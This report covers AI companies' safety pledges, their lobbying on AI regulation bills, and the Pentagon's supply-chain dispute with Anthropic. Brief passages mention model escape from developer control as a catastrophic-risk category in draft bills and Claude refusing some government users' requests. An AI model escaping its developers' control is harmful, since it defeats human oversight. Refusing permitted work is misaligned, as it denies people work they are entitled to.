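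The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are well known for worrying about advanced AI. A panel of optimists would surely have given higher marks for the plans to control superintelligence, but would have found it harder to dispute that the pause promises had changed, since anyone can compare the old and new documents.

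### Grading the paperwork

All three scorecards depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, and a company can be safe without disclosing much. Wang's team acknowledges that most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to describe how, but it would have scored zero for withholding that information.

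Scores can also overstate what companies have done. The highest marks in the White House study were for labelling AI-generated images and sound, where 14 companies scored 100%, but many of them make no image or sound models and so had nothing to label. SaferAI's team checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether it was set at the right level. In early 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous abilities. It released Grok 4 that July, and the model exceeded the draft's limits on hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted those limits.

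Grading companies on disclosure can even penalise honesty. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It admitted that the testing finished only after many employees had been using the model for some time, and the experts criticised it for that. Its competitors may do the same or worse, but they had disclosed nothing on the subject for the experts to criticise.

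The institute's index comes closest to measuring safety itself, because it counts test results and incidents. The institute gave xAI an F for current harms, partly because people had used Grok to make sexualised images. But it had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. Someone with access to a company's records could check whether it follows its own rules, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends such reviews. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them when the paper came out.

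### Broken, revised or too vague to break

Complaints about broken promises in AI often cover very different kinds of conduct. Mistral, the French developer, broke a promise outright. It agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but the institute's experts found that it still had none in the summer of 2026. Mistral told Axios that the index is unfair to companies with open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral agreed to publish a framework.

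Anthropic openly revised its commitment to pause in February 2026. People who had relied on the old commitment had a right to be angry, but they could at least read the company's argument and respond to it.

The White House promise to protect children was so vague that Wang's team counted any constructive step as keeping it. They gave Meta the point because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abusive material there. The team came to doubt that such general commitments mean much.

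Google's changes to its safety framework are harder to classify. In version 2.0, one warning sign was a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its pace in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". It also let Google justify releasing a model by arguing that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for the changes. Google did not hide the new text, but outsiders had to compare the two versions and guess whether the company had learned something or wanted more freedom.

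Several companies now measure their own risk against their rivals'. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a dangerous model from anyone else could loosen the limit on Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and Meta, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, each one that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

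California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. This should make companies more likely to keep their written promises, and also more careful about what they promise. The state would have a decent case against a company that wrote "we will pause" and then carried on, but would struggle if the company had written only "we may consider pausing".

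## Company leaders' stated support for regulation and their lobbying

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any developer that broke the agency's safety rules. He also recommended independent audits. His proposal would have been external regulation in the full sense, meaning binding rules made and enforced by a body the company does not control. It was much stricter than the power California gave itself more than two years later to fine developers who ignore their own safety frameworks.

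That September Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked a closed meeting of technology leaders whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai were among those present, and Schumer said everyone raised a hand. Because raising a hand committed them to nothing, the companies' actions once legislators had written a bill are better evidence of what they wanted.

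### Altman in Washington and Brussels

TIME, which had obtained OpenAI's correspondence with European officials, reported in June 2023 that the company had been lobbying the European Union to soften its AI Act. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along the same lines. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it gave their makers lighter duties. About a week after his Senate testimony, Altman had said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the remark.

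The lobbying does not flatly contradict the testimony, because Altman had asked for licences only above a threshold and GPT-3 was a weak model by 2023. His later testimony is harder to reconcile with the first. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". OpenAI's models were by then far more capable than in 2023, so by his own earlier reasoning the case for licences had become stronger. He may have changed his mind. By September 2026 he was again among the technology leaders asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

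### SB 1047

The first serious American bill was SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model then on the market was known to have used. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

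OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules about such serious risks should come from the federal government. Meta objected that developers would avoid releasing open models if they might be liable for what other people did with them. Musk, who had a competing company by then, said the decision was tough but California should probably pass the bill.

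Anthropic asked for amendments that would punish companies for harm they caused instead of policing their precautions in advance, and that would remove a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted most of them. The amended bill did not create the kind of regulator Anthropic opposed, and it generally let the attorney general sue only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Dario Amodei then gave the bill lukewarm support, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

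More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of what people used them for.

OpenAI replied that it supported regulation at the federal level. That summer it had endorsed bills to establish the government's AI Safety Institute permanently in law. But the institute tested models only if companies volunteered them, so it had no power to bind OpenAI, unlike the state rule the company opposed.

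### The three state laws that passed

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It dropped the general duty to prevent catastrophes and focused on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

| Bill | What it required | How the text changed | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Lost the proposed regulator and most enforcement before harm | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought amendments, then gave qualified support |
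| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Lost independent audits planned for 2030 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked that other commitments count as compliance; Meta called it a positive step; trade groups that include Google opposed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Lost a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million | Anthropic criticised an early text; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one; an alliance co-founded by Meta called the early text unworkable |
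| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Published safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 | Included the audits that California had removed | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI now wants audits in every state law |

OpenAI told Newsom in August 2025 that a company should count as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Kwon later said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it should fit with other standards. The final law partly met OpenAI's request by allowing California to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports.

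In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But in June 2025, just after the New York legislature approved RAISE, Jack Clark said that the company had no position on the bill, that it was too broad, and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it, replied that it covered only the very largest developers. Anthropic praised the law after Governor Kathy Hochul cut the fines and brought the text close to that of California's law.

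Amodei writes that Anthropic began by supporting modest laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, he argues, whereas disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. People outside the industry make the same argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But disclosure laws required little of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models. Its support for SB 53 is good evidence that it wanted competitors to do the same, and weaker evidence that it would accept a rule it found burdensome.

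In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. The two companies have since split over a Massachusetts state senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with the other big technology companies over the proposal. The AI industry therefore does not lobby as a single group, at least on state laws.

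Google's position is the hardest to trace because trade associations did so much of the arguing. An association can oppose a bill for dozens of members without any of them having to defend that opposition in public.

### The subpoenas

While California was considering SB 53, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit against it to demand documents by subpoena from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which had helped draft support for SB 53.

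Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote in October 2025 that while he and his wife were having dinner, a sheriff's deputy had come to his door with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people working on the bill.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was paying for it. The question was legitimate, since Musk had once given the Future of Life Institute $10 million and a secret campaign by a competitor would have been relevant to the case. But Encode and The Midas Project both said they had received no money from Musk, and messages about SB 53 would have revealed little about who funded them. A request limited to financial records would have answered OpenAI's stated question. Even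 Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten supporters of the bill. But whatever the reason for a broad subpoena, a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer it, and other groups could see that.

### Federal law against state law

After losing ground in the states, much of the industry turned to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state rules in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times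 as far too blunt, since no federal standard existed to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn by attaching a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), members of Congress declared their "strong opposition" to reviving a "sweeping moratorium". Republicans dropped the measure in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in". Trump then signed an order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws, but the order can't itself repeal those laws.

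The next proposals offered something in return for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws on how companies develop AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The laws the draft would displace include California's rule on disclosing training data, which xAI had sued to block, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

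They introduced a narrower version in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, its preemption covered three functions instead of everything to do with development. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

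In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that month that OpenAI was also the most supportive company in separate bipartisan talks on the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted a federal role but supported no binding federal audit. Its position changed after three states had passed laws and others were writing more, when a single national rule would have been simpler for the company.

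*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose stated positions differ a good deal. Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws as a bridge to a national standard. Google defers to the federal government on national security but takes no explicit position on preemption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has complained about the current patchwork of rules. Meta writes only about cooperation between the laboratories and the federal government.

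### Anthropic's own bill

A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 let readers compare the company's public position with the text it was showing lawmakers. The company said the draft represented its published proposals, which it had promoted since June. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same numbers, but its definition of catastrophic risk requires the danger to be "foreseeable and material" and does not mention imminence.

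Amodei had written that private evaluators should be "authorized and inspected by the government" and meet certain standards. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators could certify themselves under the draft bill, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

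The draft also gave the government a weaker power to block model releases than Amodei wanted. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of releasing it. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and bar state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

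There is a respectable reason for involving a court. Amodei's essay had called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the Pentagon had spent much of the year punishing Anthropic for refusing its terms. After that, Anthropic might well fear giving an official the power to stop its products. Hashim accepts that the draft came from this fear, and he credits it with good rules on security and on models that escape containment. But a judge can review an official's decision without reconsidering the whole case from the beginning, and fear of the government doesn't explain why the evaluators needed no qualifications.

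After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The company deserves credit for this, though the revision came only after someone gave the draft to Politico.

### Money in the midterms

Lobbying budgets had been growing since Altman's testimony. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that figure covers its lobbying on all issues. The elections of November 2026 involved much larger sums, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates.

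Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. The group wanted a national framework in place of state laws. Its main backers were Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million that year, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, part of a rival network that supports candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. Meta put about $65 million into its own super PACs, largely for state elections.

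Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to campaign finance totals compiled by The Intercept and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Although the donors' interest was in AI regulation, some of the advertisements attacked him for his former job at the data company Palantir and its work for the immigration authorities. One of Leading the Future's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

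Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, so the money may not have decided the race. Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Legislators in other states could conclude that writing an AI law draws millions of dollars in spending against them, or that it makes them nationally known.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes super PACs turning to more cautious tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in its accounts. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

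*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million across the cycle, and that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. About $170 million of the total was cryptocurrency money, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI groups' largest bet of the general election failed in that state and that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

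The AI industry also funds Public First, so it is not a neutral judge. Election results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI, because Republicans did badly in many races where nobody spent AI money. Claims of success also deserve suspicion. White shows that a cryptocurrency network called Fairshake advertised a win rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

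Anthropic's gift does not seem to have won it agreement. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In September, ARI (2026) and dozens of other groups sent the Senate their minimum terms for a federal law: safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The draft that leaked from Anthropic a month later did not meet their terms on government safety standards or state freedom.

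### The three federal proposals in December 2026

By 4 December, three serious proposals to regulate AI were before Congress, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

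Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to examine developers and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not put his name to the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which also relies on independent organisations but would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

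The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models did unintended things that harmed third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,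 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company’s promise".

The companies have given the bills little support. OpenAI endorsed parts of the July version of FRONTIER, which still overrode some state laws, but that endorsement doesn't automatically extend to the revised bill. The text of the other two bills was only days old, so the companies' earlier statements are the best guide to the positions they will take.

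Anthropic's published position is close to MONITOR, but its leaked draft would have made blocking a release far harder than any of the three would. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main testing body and has not said whether it should be able to stop a release. Google prefers an organisation funded and supervised much like the one Hassabis proposed, with developers certifying their own models to it, which is hard to reconcile with official approval. Meta rejects review before release, and Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a model "even by a month" could make America lose its lead, so Meta would have reason to oppose all three.

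The current Congress is very unlikely to pass the bills before it ends in early January, when they will expire. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. In October, some Democrats were more worried that Republicans would use the weeks before it begins to force through a bill of their own choosing (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

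### Opposing a bad bill

The companies generally reply that someone who wants good regulation can still oppose a bad bill, and they are right. Nancy Pelosi and many academics opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it a year before signing SB 53. Opposing one bill is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives.

A series of refusals is more informative than a single one, particularly if the company's reasons keep changing. A company that sincerely opposes a bill should be able to say publicly which amendments would win its support, and then support the bill if they are made. Anthropic did roughly this over SB 1047, although its eventual support was weak. OpenAI's main objection was to any state law on the subject, which no amendment by California could have resolved. The fair test of that objection is what OpenAI did in Washington, where it took two more years to back a compulsory audit.

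The text a company gives to lawmakers in private should also match what its leaders say in public. Outsiders can rarely check this, but they can with Anthropic's draft, which fell well short of Amodei's essay on evaluators. If companies published the amendments and draft bills they send to legislators, outsiders could make the comparison without relying on leaks.

OpenAI welcomed the final RAISE Act in December 2025 while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign against the man who wrote it. Brockman is free to disagree with his company, but legislators will reasonably consider both its statement and his spending. OpenAI could dispel much of the suspicion about its support for regulation by backing the revised FRONTIER Act, which now leaves stronger state laws in place. If it supports audits only in return for preemption of state laws, its critics will have a much stronger case.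 The MONITOR Act is an even more direct test for Altman because it contains something very like the licensing system he requested in 2023.

The most useful test of Anthropic's support for regulation would be a rule that hurts its business. It already did most of what SB 53 requires, but the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could interfere with its plans for years. Google's position would be easier to judge if it said in its own name what its trade associations have been saying for it. Meta has the least inconsistency to explain, because it has mostly opposed binding rules openly and spent its money accordingly. Its consistency has no bearing on whether the rules are needed.

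## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits on use

The complaint that private founders have too much say over AI usually comes from people outside government. In February 2026, the Pentagon made the same complaint about Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

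### The negotiations

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but Anthropic's terms had always ruled out the two uses it later refused to allow.

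In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei exchanged respectful emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI.

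Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

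Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Its refusal to promise to avoid both uses therefore seemed strange, though the two sides may have defined "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last compromise included legal wording that would have let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

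On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just called the company hostile in a memo, emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

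### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. Sam Altman said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had wanted. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy to define the limits.

In a memo to staff that day, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines. The Information published the memo on 4 March, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day.

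Altman had answered criticism of the deal before the memo leaked. He conceded that OpenAI had rushed and that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he had the contract amended to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment suggests that Amodei had a point about the original wording, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. Altman also told employees that they might think a strike on Iran was good and an invasion of Venezuela bad, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript seen by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt.

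Google's deal that spring also covered any lawful government purpose. The Information reported that, under the contract, Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. If so, the Pentagon could accept a statement against these uses as long as the supplier could not enforce it.

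Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in court.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. The older law, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Challenges to actions taken under the 2018 law go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

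Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case on section 3252 and on the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. She suspended them all in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

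Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't accept this. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

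The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

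A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority held that this was enough to count as manipulating a product to deny its use, even without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found it irrelevant that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one in training.

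Katsas also pointed to occasions when Claude refused requests from government users, and to a dispute over its use in an operation abroad. Both look minor in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use, reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. But a commander who hears that a supplier asked about a raid may reasonably wonder how it will act in future operations.

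In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects that the majority turned a defense against foreign spying into a possible way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court.

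The two courts reached different conclusions about "supply chain risk" because they were applying different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. Their findings about Hegseth's reasons are harder to reconcile. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while the D.C. majority found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. A dispute over a military contract could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it.

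As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. The Justice Department had already retreated from Hegseth's post by telling Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

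Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

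### Elected officials and private suppliers

Neither court decided who ought to set the limits on military AI. The government's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elects a chief executive.
2. The law already limits what the military may do.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of a military decision away from elected authority.
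4. Soldiers can't depend on a tool that might refuse a lawful order.

It concludes that a supplier must allow every lawful use or lose the military's business. Anthropic's argument starts from the supplier's freedom to say no:

1. A company may decline to sell its product for a particular use, and the customer may go elsewhere.
2. Today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.
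3. Surveillance law lags behind AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.
4. A lawful use can therefore still be dangerous or undemocratic.

Anthropic concludes that it may keep its two limits, at least for now.

In 2022 Elon Musk also set a limit on military use when he refused to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He did not want the company to be complicit in a major escalation. If a company may decline uses it thinks wrong, Musk was entitled to refuse, yet many people who admire Amodei's refusal were appalled by Musk's. The cases differ in that Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to, while the Pentagon had known Anthropic's terms from the start and Hegseth said he had many other vendors.

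Some of Anthropic's conduct may have been closer to Musk's than its public statement suggested. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions depended on a phone call, the company would have more influence over a live operation than it would under a flat prohibition, because Amodei might have to decide during an attack whether to grant one.

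The argument that the Pentagon can buy from another company also depends on the terms other suppliers offer. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same enforceable limits, the Pentagon would have had few comparable models to buy, and three companies would in effect have set the policy.

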